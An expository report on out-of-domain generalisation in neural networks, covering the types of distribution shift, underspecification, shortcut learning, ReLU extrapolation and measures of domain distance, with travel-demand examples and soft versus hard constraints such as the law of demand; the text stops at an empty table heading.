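# Why neural networks fail outside their training domain, and whether behavioural constraints improve transfer

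## What counts as a new domain, and what counts as a constraint

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights so that the function's outputs match known examples. Such networks recognise objects in photographs, estimate the risk of disease from patient records and forecast how people will travel. They usually predict well on new examples from the same source as their training data. Their accuracy often falls on data from another hospital, camera or city, and some of their outputs stop making sense. For example, a network may predict that more people will take the bus if fares rise. Researchers call the difference between the training data and the new data a distribution shift, and they call the ability to predict well despite it out-of-domain generalisation.

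Some remedies give the network knowledge that the training examples do not make plain. For instance, economists expect demand to fall as the price rises, and a designer can build that expectation into the network as a constraint on how its outputs may respond to its inputs. A network can satisfy the constraint in a new domain and still predict badly there, so whether it satisfies the constraint and whether it predicts well are separate questions.

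### Risk, and the premise of ordinary training

In a travel survey, each record holds inputs x (the cost and duration of the trip by car, by bus and on foot, and the traveller's age and income) and an output y, the mode of travel the person chose. Statisticians treat the records as draws from a joint probability distribution p(x, y), which describes how often each combination of inputs and output occurs. It has two parts: p(x), how common each sort of trip is, and p(y | x), how people choose when they face trip x. The choice is still probabilistic when x is known, since two travellers with the same recorded costs, times and incomes may choose different modes. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats y as probabilistic given x because this allows for noisy labels and unrecorded causes.

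A loss function L scores each prediction f(x) against the actual y, with higher scores for worse predictions. The expected loss over the whole distribution is the risk:

R(f; p) = average of L(y, f(x)) when (x, y) comes from p

Nobody can compute this, because nobody knows p. The statistician Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, described the usual substitute, which is the average loss over the n training examples:

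E(f) = (1/n) × [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ))]

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the function with the smallest E, which ordinary network training attempts to do. Least squares and maximum likelihood are special cases of ERM. Vapnik explained that minimising E instead of R is sound when E approaches R uniformly as n grows, meaning simultaneously for every function the network could represent. Otherwise, training may select a function whose E is low only by chance.

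All of this assumes that p(x) and p(y | x), though unknown, stay fixed, as they do in Vapnik's example. A network trained by ERM on 9,709 digits from a US postal database misread 5.1% of another 2,007 digits from the same database. The test digits were new samples from the same distribution. ERM gives no comparable guarantee about R(f; q), the risk under a different target distribution q, and training on more postal digits would not provide one.

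The same dataset can be used for in-domain and out-of-domain tests, depending on how it is split. *Deep neural networks for choice analysis* (Feng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) splits 10,000 trips from a travel survey in both ways. The in-domain test holds out a random 20% of trips, which resemble the training trips. The out-of-domain test holds out the 20% with the highest driving cost. Feng and colleagues present this second test as a proxy for moving a model from one city to another, though it is probably a mild one, since all the travellers come from one region and one survey.

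A domain is a source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs and outputs. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, reserves "domain" for cases where the rule relating inputs to outputs has changed and refers to new "distributions" where only the population differs, while acknowledging that authors use these terms in overlapping ways. The broader sense is more practical because someone who takes a model to a new city seldom knows in advance which part of the distribution will differ.

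### Which part of the distribution changes

The joint distribution factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) × p(x) = p(x | y) × p(y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) uses this identity to classify shifts by which factor changes. In covariate shift ("covariate" means "input" in statistics), p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The brightness and contrast change, but the objects keep the same labels.

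In label shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) introduces the idea with a flu outbreak, in which more people have flu and the symptoms it produces stay the same. But the probability of flu given a symptom changes. Suppose that 80% of people with flu cough, as do 20% of people without it. When 5% of the population has flu, someone with a cough has a 17% chance of having it; when 20% has flu, that chance is 50%. A network trained at the 5% rate will underestimate the chance of flu during the outbreak and miss cases.

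Concept shift, or concept drift, is a change in p(y | x) while p(x) stays the same. Two cities might have identical fares, journey times and incomes, but people in one of them avoid the bus because the stops feel unsafe at night. A network that had learned to predict bus use perfectly in one city would be wrong about the other. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* calls this perhaps the hardest of these shifts to adapt to, since p(y | x) is what a predictive model estimates.

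The risk of concept shift depends on the kind of data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that shifts in images are mostly shifts in the inputs, because people label pictures consistently, whereas tabular data often shows changes in p(y | x), because tables leave out variables that matter. This concern applies to travel surveys, which are tabular. The type of shift therefore depends partly on which variables were recorded. In the example of the unsafe bus stops, the difference between the two cities would have been a covariate shift if the survey had recorded safety.

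Calling a change covariate shift means assuming that the rule relating inputs to choices stays the same in the new domain, which the training data alone can't confirm. If the training survey contains no fare above £5, collecting more responses over the same range of fares won't establish how people choose at £8. A network can therefore fit every training example and still be wrong about choices at £8.

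Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, divide the features behind an input into those that determine the label and those that do not. A picture of an aeroplane deserves the label "airplane" whatever the plane's colour, and whether it is flying or on the ground. Trouble comes from the features that do not determine the label, and it can come in two ways:

- **Diversity shift**: the new data contain features that training never covered, while the labelling rule stays the same. A network that has seen only parked aeroplanes now meets them in the air.
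- **Correlation shift**: a feature occurs in both domains, but it no longer goes with the same label. In one city the students live along the tram line, and a network learns that students take the tram. In the next city they live on the far side of town.

The standard example of correlation shift is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. Colour and label are strongly correlated in the training data, and the correlation is reversed in the test data. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski et al., 2026) traces such correlations to a hidden variable that drives both the feature and the label. In the tram example, this variable is distance from the line.

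Whether training data covers a region depends on how large the gaps in the data are relative to how quickly the correct output varies across them. Dimitriadis and colleagues illustrate this with a wavy surface, the product of two cosines, from which they remove patches of training data. When the patches are small compared with the waves, a model can fill them in from their surroundings, and test points inside them still count as in-distribution. A single hole about as wide as a wave can hide a whole rise or fall, so test points inside it count as diversity shift.

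*OoD-Bench* describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift, but its definition is narrower in one respect. If the new city merely has more pensioners and fewer students, and both groups behave as their counterparts did in training, the inputs have shifted but neither diversity shift nor correlation shift has occurred.

### The fare and the logit model

A behavioural constraint is a requirement on how a model's outputs respond to its inputs. The main example in this report is from travel forecasting, where raising the fare of one mode, with everything else unchanged, should not raise that mode's share of trips. This is an instance of the law of demand, the inverse relation between price and quantity demanded. Feng and colleagues point out that economists are more confident that the law holds for whole markets than for individuals, whose choices can be erratic.

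Forecasters have a classical model that respects the rule, the multinomial logit. As Small (2005), in *Fundamentals of Economic Demand Modeling*, sets out, it rests on work by the economist Daniel McFadden. Each traveller assigns every mode a utility and takes the mode with the highest. Utility has a part V that the analyst can model from the records and a random part that stands for everything unobserved. If the random parts are independent across modes and all follow one particular bell-like curve, the extreme-value distribution, the probability of choosing mode i is

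P(i) = exp(V(i)) / [sum of exp(V(j)) over all modes j]

V is usually a weighted sum, such as a constant plus β(time) × time plus β(cost) × cost. The analyst estimates the coefficients by maximum likelihood, so the logit is also fitted by ERM.

TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a web version of the course that Koppelman and Bhat (2006) wrote for the US Federal Transit Administration, models a commute with a time coefficient of −0.045 for each minute and a cost coefficient of −0.004 for each cent. Driving alone takes 25 minutes and costs $1.75, sharing a ride takes 28 minutes and costs $0.75, and transit takes 55 minutes and costs $1.25. The model gives the three modes shares of 73.1%, 14.8% and 12.1%. Raising the transit fare by 50 cents lowers transit's utility by 0.2 and its share to 10.1%, and the other two modes gain the difference.

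The slope of a mode's share, P, with respect to its own cost is β(cost) × P × (1 − P), where β(cost) is the cost coefficient. Since P lies between 0 and 1, the slope has the same sign as β(cost) at every fare. If the coefficient is negative, a higher cost therefore lowers the predicted share for every traveller, including travellers in cities the model was not trained on. Estimation can still produce a positive coefficient, and TFResource advises rejecting any specification that does. The model relies on an analyst to make this check, which requires reading only one line of output.

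### Soft and hard constraints

A neural network puts layers of nonlinear transformations between the inputs and the utilities. Without those layers, as Feng and colleagues note, the network reduces to the logit. Because of them, it has no single cost coefficient to inspect. The slope with respect to cost varies with the fare and the traveller, and it can be negative in most places and positive in a few. ERM alone will not correct the positive slopes, because the loss depends on the predictions and not on their slopes.

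The designer can change what training minimises:

average loss + λ × violation

For the fare rule, the violation might be the slope of the predicted share with respect to the fare, averaged over the training trips, with negative slopes counted as zero. The number λ, the regularisation strength, sets how heavily this soft constraint, or penalty, counts in training. At λ = 0, this is plain ERM. As λ grows, the model breaks the rule less but fits the training data less closely.

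Adding a penalty to the loss is an old technique. Vapnik's paper includes weight decay, which adds a multiple of the squared size of the weights to the loss, and reports that a network using a special form of it misread 4.1% of the postal digits, compared with 5.1% for plain ERM. But weight decay is not a behavioural constraint, because it limits the weights themselves and encodes no assumption about fares or anything else in the world.

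A hard constraint is part of the model's form, so no setting of the weights can break it. Feng and colleagues test one in TasteNet, a hybrid in which a small network takes a traveller's characteristics as input and outputs that traveller's logit coefficients. If the network's raw output for the cost coefficient is b, the model uses −exp(−b), which is negative for any b.

Soft and hard constraints differ considerably when a model is used in a new domain. A soft constraint adds a penalty only at the inputs where training evaluates it, normally the training examples, so it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the rule at fares beyond them. A hard constraint applies the rule at every input, even where the rule is false. Feng and colleagues count it as an advantage of soft constraints that they let some travellers depart from the rule when the data strongly support it, which is reasonable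 with real survey respondents.

### Prediction error and irregular response

A constrained network needs to be evaluated separately on prediction error and irregular responses. Prediction error is the difference between the model's predictions and the observed outcomes. An irregular response is a change in output that breaks a known rule about direction, size or feasibility, such as a transport mode's predicted share rising when its fare rises. An analyst can find one by changing an input and checking how the prediction changes, without knowing the true outcome.

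A survey usually records a given trip at one fare only. The loss measures the model's error at that fare, but the predicted response to a fare change also depends on the prediction at a fare the traveller never faced. A model can therefore have a low loss and still get the response wrong, or the reverse. In the commute example, suppose transit's true share is 12.1% at $1.25 and 10.1% at $1.75. A model that predicts 11.0% and then 11.2% is off by 1.1 percentage points at each fare, but it wrongly predicts that transit's share rises with the fare. A model that predicts 20% and then 15% correctly predicts a fall, but its errors are much larger.

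Real data show the same gap between predictive accuracy and plausible behaviour. Feng and colleagues compared an unconstrained network with the logit on the random split of the Chicago trips. The network predicted better, with a log-likelihood of −1351.9 against the logit's −1426.3 (closer to zero is better). Yet its predicted demand fell as cost rose in only 88.8% of test cases, against 99.8% for the logit. Domain shift can't explain this, because the training and test trips came from the same domain.

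A model with a regular response can still make wrong predictions. Suppose two thirds of commuters drive and one third take a blue bus, and a rival firm starts running identical red buses on the same route. The drivers should keep driving, and the bus passengers should divide between the two colours. The logit model has a fare response with the right sign throughout, but it predicts that driving falls to one half and each bus gets a quarter, because its formula fixes the ratio between any two modes' shares regardless of what other modes are available.

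A subtler case is McFadden's use of the logit to forecast demand for BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, before it opened. According to his account in Access Magazine, the official forecast was about 15% of work trips and his team's was 6.3%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. But the team had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would keep using the bus once BART was running. He concluded that they had been, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons".

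## Why a network that fits its training data can go wrong outside it

A neural network can give correct answers on its training data and still have learned the wrong rule, because many rules fit any finite set of examples. Training tends to find a simple one, and the network's architecture largely determines what that rule predicts beyond the data.

### Many rules fit the same data

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors with about the same in-domain test error. The procedure compares predictors only by that error, so arbitrary details determine which one it returns. One such detail is the random seed, a number that fixes the network's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

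D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others a day while almost everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. The number of infected people then grows at a daily rate of β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only that difference. Growth is 0.2 a day with β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also with β = 0.6 and D = 2.5. Both pairs fit the early weeks equally well, but the first epidemic peaks with 30% of the population infected at once and the second with 6%. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the model itself, so its form was correct. They fitted it by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The starting value of D determined the forecast, and some of the predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart.

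Training data constrain neural networks much less, since these networks often have more weights than training examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

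The same thing happened with a network that detects diabetic eye disease. Two copies that differed only in random seed were about equally well calibrated on images from the four camera types in the training data, meaning that their predicted risks matched actual disease rates about equally well. Their calibration differed markedly on images from a fifth camera type.

Underspecification also affects linear models whose inputs are strongly correlated. In a genetic study of eye pressure, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors by choosing different representatives from groups of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. The predictors had similar errors on British test subjects, but their errors on other subjects varied widely. The rank correlation between the two errors was 0.135. Travel surveys have a similar problem, because trip cost and duration both rise with distance.

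More recent work suggests that larger models are less sensitive to the seed, at least on common material. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of language models that differed only in seed. The predictions diverged partway through training, then converged again in the larger models but not in the smaller ones. Agreement was slower and less reliable for rare words and for content words. This is evidence about how much training leaves undetermined, but not about accuracy in a new domain, because models that agree can all be wrong.

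Differences between seeds explain only part of the loss of accuracy in the ImageNet experiment. D'Amour and colleagues tested the 50 networks on ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of object in unusual settings and positions. Accuracy averaged 25.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. If the choice of seed were the main cause, some of the 50 should have done well, but they all did about equally badly. D'Amour and colleagues consider reseeding a conservative test, since it samples only a few of the rules that fit the data. Even so, a failure common to all 50 networks suggests that something pushes every run towards the same kind of rule.

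### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on in-domain tests and fails on out-of-domain ones. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve this task by shape, by location or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Their network used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects moved. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in the image, could not have taken this shortcut. Restricting the architecture would therefore have ruled out the location rule without any new data.

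They also describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but poorly on X-rays from new ones. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan, and used this together with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. Empirical risk minimisation favours any feature that lowers the training loss, even one unrelated to disease.

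A network trained on a travel survey could make a similar mistake. Long car trips cost more than short ones, and few people walk twenty miles, so people in the survey often drive when driving costs more. The network could use cost as a sign of distance and predict that more people will drive if driving becomes more expensive. Its predictions for the surveyed trips might still be good, because cost and distance rise together in the survey. A new road toll would break that link by raising the cost of a trip without making it longer.

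How much in-domain accuracy a network loses by giving up a shortcut depends on whether the intended features are sufficient on their own. In the stars and moons example, shape predicts the label perfectly, so a network loses no accuracy by ignoring location. D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with what they call structural failure, using the example of a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Those marks may reflect information that isn't otherwise in the image, in which case the most accurate in-domain predictor has to use them, and a constraint that forbids this will raise in-domain error.

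### Why training prefers simple features

Geirhos's network could have used shape, so the existence of a shortcut doesn't explain why the network learned it. Researchers call the general tendency to learn simpler features simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. They constructed data with 50 features, each sufficient to predict the label. For one feature, a boundary with one piece separated the two classes. For the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so the boundary needed four pieces.

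Shuffling the values of the simple feature among the test examples after training reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex features had no effect. Similarly, when handwritten digits were stacked on top of photographs of cars and trucks, every network tested relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

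In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while the complex features predicted it perfectly. The networks still used the simple feature and reached about 95% test accuracy. When Shah and colleagues removed that feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100%. These datasets are artificial and were chosen to make the effect visible. Features in real data are seldom so easy to separate.

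Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguished how reliably a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. They made a feature more available by, for example, multiplying its values. When the more available feature predicted the label 85% of the time and the less available one 90%, their networks relied on the more available feature more than the statistically best classifier would. Linear models showed almost none of this bias, but it appeared with a single layer of nonlinear units and grew as they added layers. In images, making an object larger was enough to produce it. Recording a fare in pence rather than pounds multiplies its values by 100, so it would presumably make the fare more available to a network. This is a good reason to put inputs on a common scale before training.

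Networks also tend to learn simple patterns first. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reviews evidence that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, learn relations among a few inputs before more complicated ones. Once a simple feature predicts most examples correctly, the loss on those examples is small, so gradient descent changes the network very little. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes how the examples that fit this shortcut eventually contribute so little to the gradient that the few examples contradicting it dominate, which can be enough for a capable model to overcome the bias. If the training data contain no such counterexamples, training does not correct the shortcut.

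### More data can remove a shortcut or add one

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a formula for when a network will switch from one feature to another. They treat training as if it were an attempt to transmit the N training labels in as few bits as possible. The sender must first describe a prediction rule p and then correct its errors, at a total cost of

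L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the length of the rule's description and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions require. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per label, while a complex rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1. The simple rule is cheaper up to 2,250 examples, and the complex one is cheaper after that.

If the complex rule is the intended one, more data therefore removes the shortcut. But the most predictive rule may instead identify which environment an example came from, such as the hospital where an X-ray was taken, and adjust its prediction accordingly. Such a rule can require a long description, so a network learns it only when trained on more than a moderate amount of data. Marty and colleagues conclude that there can be a range of dataset sizes in which a network relies on the right features, with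 a simple shortcut below that range and a complicated one above it.

The researchers tested this on handwritten digits, adding a colour as an easy cue and a small watermark as a difficult one. Across their configurations, the dataset size at which the formula predicted a switch correlated at 0.976 with the size at which trained networks actually switched. However, the networks switched gradually, while the formula predicts an abrupt change. The test also used features that the researchers could separate and vary, so it is unclear how well anyone could locate the window in an ordinary dataset.

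The variety of the data matters as well as the amount. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports an experiment in which particular tokens always played particular roles during training, and the test prompts reversed those roles. Models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed the test, but models trained with a larger vocabulary passed, which suggests they had learned the underlying rule. A larger vocabulary presumably makes it harder for a model to rely on associations between individual tokens and roles.

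Shortcuts also occur in much larger models trained on real data. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers according to human preferences. They used a vision-language model with about 8 billion weights to build reward models that judge answers to questions about images, and trained each on one of three datasets. On average, the reward models picked the preferred answer 91.4% of the time on new examples from the dataset they were trained on, but only 68.1% of the time on the other two datasets.

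The in-domain score depended very little on the images. When Li and colleagues removed them at test time, accuracy fell by only 2.8 points. In one dataset, the bad answers were good answers with false details inserted, so the wording alone often revealed which answer was bad. A model trained on this dataset scored 100% in-domain and 47.8% on one of the other datasets, slightly worse than guessing.

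To check whether the text shortcut caused the poor transfer, Li and colleagues trained a second model on text alone. On new datasets, the full model's accuracy was on average 39.5 points lower on examples the text-only model got wrong than on those it got right. That gap might partly reflect harder examples. They got better evidence by retraining the full model with more weight on examples the text-only model got wrong, after which average out-of-domain accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5%.

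Simplicity bias can also help, because it discourages a network from memorising noise. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) varied the strength of the bias in image classifiers and found that the most useful strength depends on the task. The best strength for classifying out-of-domain images differed from the best for resisting adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to cause an error. A general preference for simpler or more complex functions is therefore a less precise remedy than a rule about a particular input, such as the fare.

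### How a ReLU network continues a curve

Shortcuts explain errors when familiar features occur in new combinations. A fare above any in the training data raises a different problem, because the network must extend its curve into a region with no examples. How it does so depends on its hidden units. The most common kind, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so it is off until z reaches zero and then rises in a straight line. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning its output follows straight lines that change slope only where a unit switches on or off, and the slope stays constant past the last switch.

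Consider a network that predicts the share of travellers who buy a ticket at price x. It computes a utility

V(x) = 2 − 0.5x + 0.8 × max(0, x − 5.8)

and converts it into demand with the two-option logit formula, 1/(1 + e^(−V)). The true utility is 2 − 0.5x, without the last term, and the training prices run from 0 to 6. Up to 5.8 the network is exactly right. At 5.8 a unit switches on, and the slope of the utility changes from −0.5 to +0.3.

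| Price | True demand | Network's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 62% |
| 5.8 | 29% | 29% |
| 6 | 27% | 30% |
| 8 | 12% | 44% |
| 10 | 5% | 59% |

The network's error is only three percentage points at the edge of the training data, but it grows beyond that because the predictions continue along the wrong slope. At a price of 20, the network predicts that 97% of travellers will buy.

This curve would be hard to rule out using the training data. If the training prices are evenly spread, only one trip in thirty costs more than 5.8. In a survey of 10,000 trips, the true curve's expected advantage in log-likelihood is only about 0.3, so the wrong curve would fit better in roughly a third of such surveys. This is another example of underspecification, in which the difference between the candidate curves becomes serious only beyond the data.

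A unit that switches on at a price of 7 would be even harder to detect. It outputs zero for every training trip, so the gradient of the loss never changes its weights. Its initial random weights will bend the curve at 7, and checking the slope at the training prices won't reveal that bend.

The example has one input and two hidden units. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, examined larger ReLU networks trained by gradient descent on curved functions. They fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions outside the training range, along directions leading away from the origin (where all inputs are zero). The coefficient of determination, which is 1 for a perfect line, was always above 0.99. ReLU networks were already known to become linear eventually, but Xu and colleagues found that this happens almost immediately outside the training range.

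They also proved a version of the result for networks with one very wide hidden layer, under idealised training. Along any direction v from the origin, the slope of the prediction at the point tv approaches a constant as t grows, and the difference between the slope and the constant shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The constant depends on the direction and the training data. Such a network can't extend a quadratic, a cosine or a square root correctly, however well it fits one inside the training range.

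If the true function is linear, extrapolation can succeed. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network recovers a linear function everywhere, given enough examples in every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when some inputs were always negative or never varied. Prices and journey times are never negative, so raw travel data do not cover every direction. Subtracting each input's average helps by moving the origin to the middle of the data, but if inputs are correlated, some directions can still have no examples. Xu and colleagues make the same point about photographs in which camels appear only in deserts. Their theorem also assumes noiseless training outputs, but travellers' choices are noisy enough that the kink at 5.8 remains.

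Other types of hidden unit extend the curve differently. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolated well when the unit's shape resembled the function they were learning. Networks built from tanh units, which level off at both ends, could continue a tanh curve if the training range was wide enough, but they did badly on the other functions. The choice of unit therefore affects how a model predicts demand will respond to untried prices.

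### Drift towards a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as image and text inputs became less like the training data, networks' outputs usually moved towards a constant. This constant was close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input, which is the value c that minimises the average training loss. If every network continued its last slope instead, unfamiliar inputs should often produce extreme outputs.

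For squared error, c is the average training output. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, c is the frequency of each class in the training data, so a network trained on equal numbers of ten kinds of object would tend towards giving each a 10% probability.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, with shifts such as blurred faces, sketches in place of photographs, and skin images from other countries. For each shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs and used its success as a measure of how different they were. The easier the inputs were to tell apart, the closer the network's predictions were to the constant. The pattern held for several architectures and three loss functions. The evidence from text is weaker because it comes from a single set of product reviews, and Kang and colleagues kept only the test reviews that the network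 misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident about examples they misclassify, which would bring their outputs closer to the constant even without a shift.

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. After training, the weight matrices respond strongly to only a few directions, largely those that the training examples occupy. An unfamiliar image produces internal signals that lie partly outside these directions, so the multiplication yields smaller numbers. The signal shrinks further at each layer, until the biases largely determine the output. When Kang and colleagues set the signal in a late layer to zero, leaving only the biases, the output was close to the constant that minimises average loss on the training data.

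Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Adversarial changes to handwritten digits strengthened the network's internal signals and moved its outputs away from the constant. A network that estimated age from photographs of faces drifted toward the constant, as expected, when they blurred the photographs, but it predicted higher ages when they added speckled noise. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, a shortcut that would lead it to mistake the noise for strong evidence of old age.

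Drift towards a constant prediction can be useful if that constant leads to a cautious action. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer in a ten-class image task. The reward was 1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The best constant prediction is therefore −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so a network that drifts towards it will abstain. The network abstained more often as the images became less familiar, while an ordinary classifier kept naming classes.

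The two accounts of extrapolation describe different kinds of unfamiliar input. Xu and colleagues study inputs that move ever further in a fixed direction. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every input doubles the output, so the signal grows. Kang and colleagues limit the size of the input in their theory. Pixel values also have a fixed maximum, so an image becomes unfamiliar mainly through a change of pattern, which can weaken the signal. A travel model given a fare of 10 after training on fares up to 6 is closer to the first case, because the fare is a larger value of an input the model already uses. Neither account covers correlation shift, where the features are all familiar and nothing in the input would make the network's predictions more cautious.

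Even if the network drifted towards a constant, its ticket forecast would still be wrong. With evenly spread training prices, that constant would be the average demand, about 60%. Predicted demand would then rise with price, from about 30% at a price of 6 towards 60%, which violates the law of demand. True demand at a price of 10 is 5%, so a forecast near 60% would be about as wrong as the extrapolated 59%.

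## How the distance between two domains is measured

The more a new domain differs from the training data, the further a network's accuracy should fall. Researchers measure this difference in several ways, most of which require only inputs from the new domain, and these usually cost less to collect than labels. For example, a city can list its fares and journey times before anyone has surveyed how its residents travel.

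### A ceiling on error in the new domain

Take a classifier f that chooses between two classes. Let R(f; p) be its error rate in the training domain and R(f; q) its error rate in the target domain. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that

R(f; q) ≤ R(f; p) + ½ d(p, q) + J

Held-out training data give an estimate of the first term. The second contains the HΔH-divergence, d(p, q), where H is the set of classifiers that training can choose from, such as those given by all possible settings of a network's weights. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of the inputs in each domain. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those two shares across all pairs of classifiers, so it lies between 0 and 2.

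Suppose each classifier in H predicts a ticket sale whenever the price is below some threshold. Training prices are spread evenly from 0 to 6 and target prices evenly from 0 to 8. The classifiers with thresholds at 6 and 8 agree on every training trip but disagree on a quarter of the target trips. No other pair produces a larger gap, so the divergence is 0.5 and it adds 25 percentage points to the ceiling. The divergence thus measures underspecification, meaning how differently two classifiers can behave in the target domain when they make the same predictions in training.

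J is the lowest total of the two error rates that any single classifier in H can achieve. Suppose two cities have identical trips, but people make opposite choices on 30% of them. The divergence is zero, but every classifier must be wrong about those trips in one city or the other, so J is at least 0.30. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that methods for shrinking the divergence can fail when no classifier does well in both domains.

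To prove the bound, let f* be the classifier that achieves J. In the target domain, the error rate of f is at most the error rate of f* plus the rate at which the two disagree. This disagreement rate exceeds the one in the training domain by at most ½ d(p, q). In the training domain, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most R(f; p) + R(f*; p) of the time. Adding these up gives the bound.

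J can't be estimated without labels from the target domain, because J includes an error rate on that domain. Ben-David and colleagues note that anyone with enough target labels to estimate it accurately would not need a classifier trained elsewhere. In their experiments on Amazon product reviews, they assumed that J was negligible because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for books as for kitchenware, but this is harder to assume about attitudes to buses in two cities.

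The bound is also loose. Estimating the divergence from a finite sample adds an allowance for sampling error. For a linear classifier with 1,600 inputs and 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each domain, this allowance is more than 9, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that they had far too little data for meaningful numerical bounds, and *ODD* (2025) notes that such theory usually cannot predict target performance directly because divergences are hard to estimate. The bound covers only classification error, so even a tight one would not rule out a model whose predicted bus share rises with the fare.

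### Training a classifier to tell the domains apart

Finding the pair of classifiers with the largest gap is impractical even for linear models. The usual substitute, the proxy A-distance, requires only ordinary training. An analyst mixes equal numbers of inputs from the two domains, labels each with its domain, trains a classifier to recover the labels and measures its error on held-out inputs. The distance is

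2 × (1 − 2 × error)

An error of 0.10 gives 2 × (1 − 0.20) = 1.6. An error of 0.50 is no better than guessing and gives 0.

Ben-David and colleagues used this method with a linear classifier. They point out that it gives a lower limit on the divergence, but the bound needs an upper limit, so putting the proxy into the formula does not produce a guarantee. The proxy still ordered the domains sensibly, since classifiers tested on clothing reviews made more errors when trained on more distant product types.

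The proxy can also be too large for practical purposes, because a single difference is enough to separate the domains, even if it is irrelevant to the task. If a new wildlife camera prints the date in the corner of each picture, a domain classifier can use the date to separate the domains perfectly, which gives a distance of 2. The date would not reduce the accuracy of a network that identifies the animals and ignores the corner.

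### Maximum mean discrepancy and Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, compares two distributions without training a domain classifier. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose half the fares in the training data are £2 and half are £4, while half the fares in the target data are £1 and half are £5. The smallest average move comes from shifting £2 to £1 and £4 to £5, so the distance is £1.

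The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares averages. For any function of the fare, one can take its average in each domain and subtract. The MMD is the largest difference that any function in a chosen family produces. If the family contains only straight lines with slopes between −1 and 1, the MMD is the gap between the average fares, which is zero here because both averages are £3. Analysts therefore use richer families, which they define through a kernel k(a, b), a score for how similar two inputs are. The MMD then has a simple formula:

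MMD² = average k within training + average k within target − 2 × average k across the two

With the kernel exp(−(a − b)²/2), the fares above give 0.568 + 0.500 − 2 × 0.309 = 0.450, so the MMD is 0.67. Moving the target fares further away shows how the measures differ:

| Target fares | Gap in averages | MMD | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
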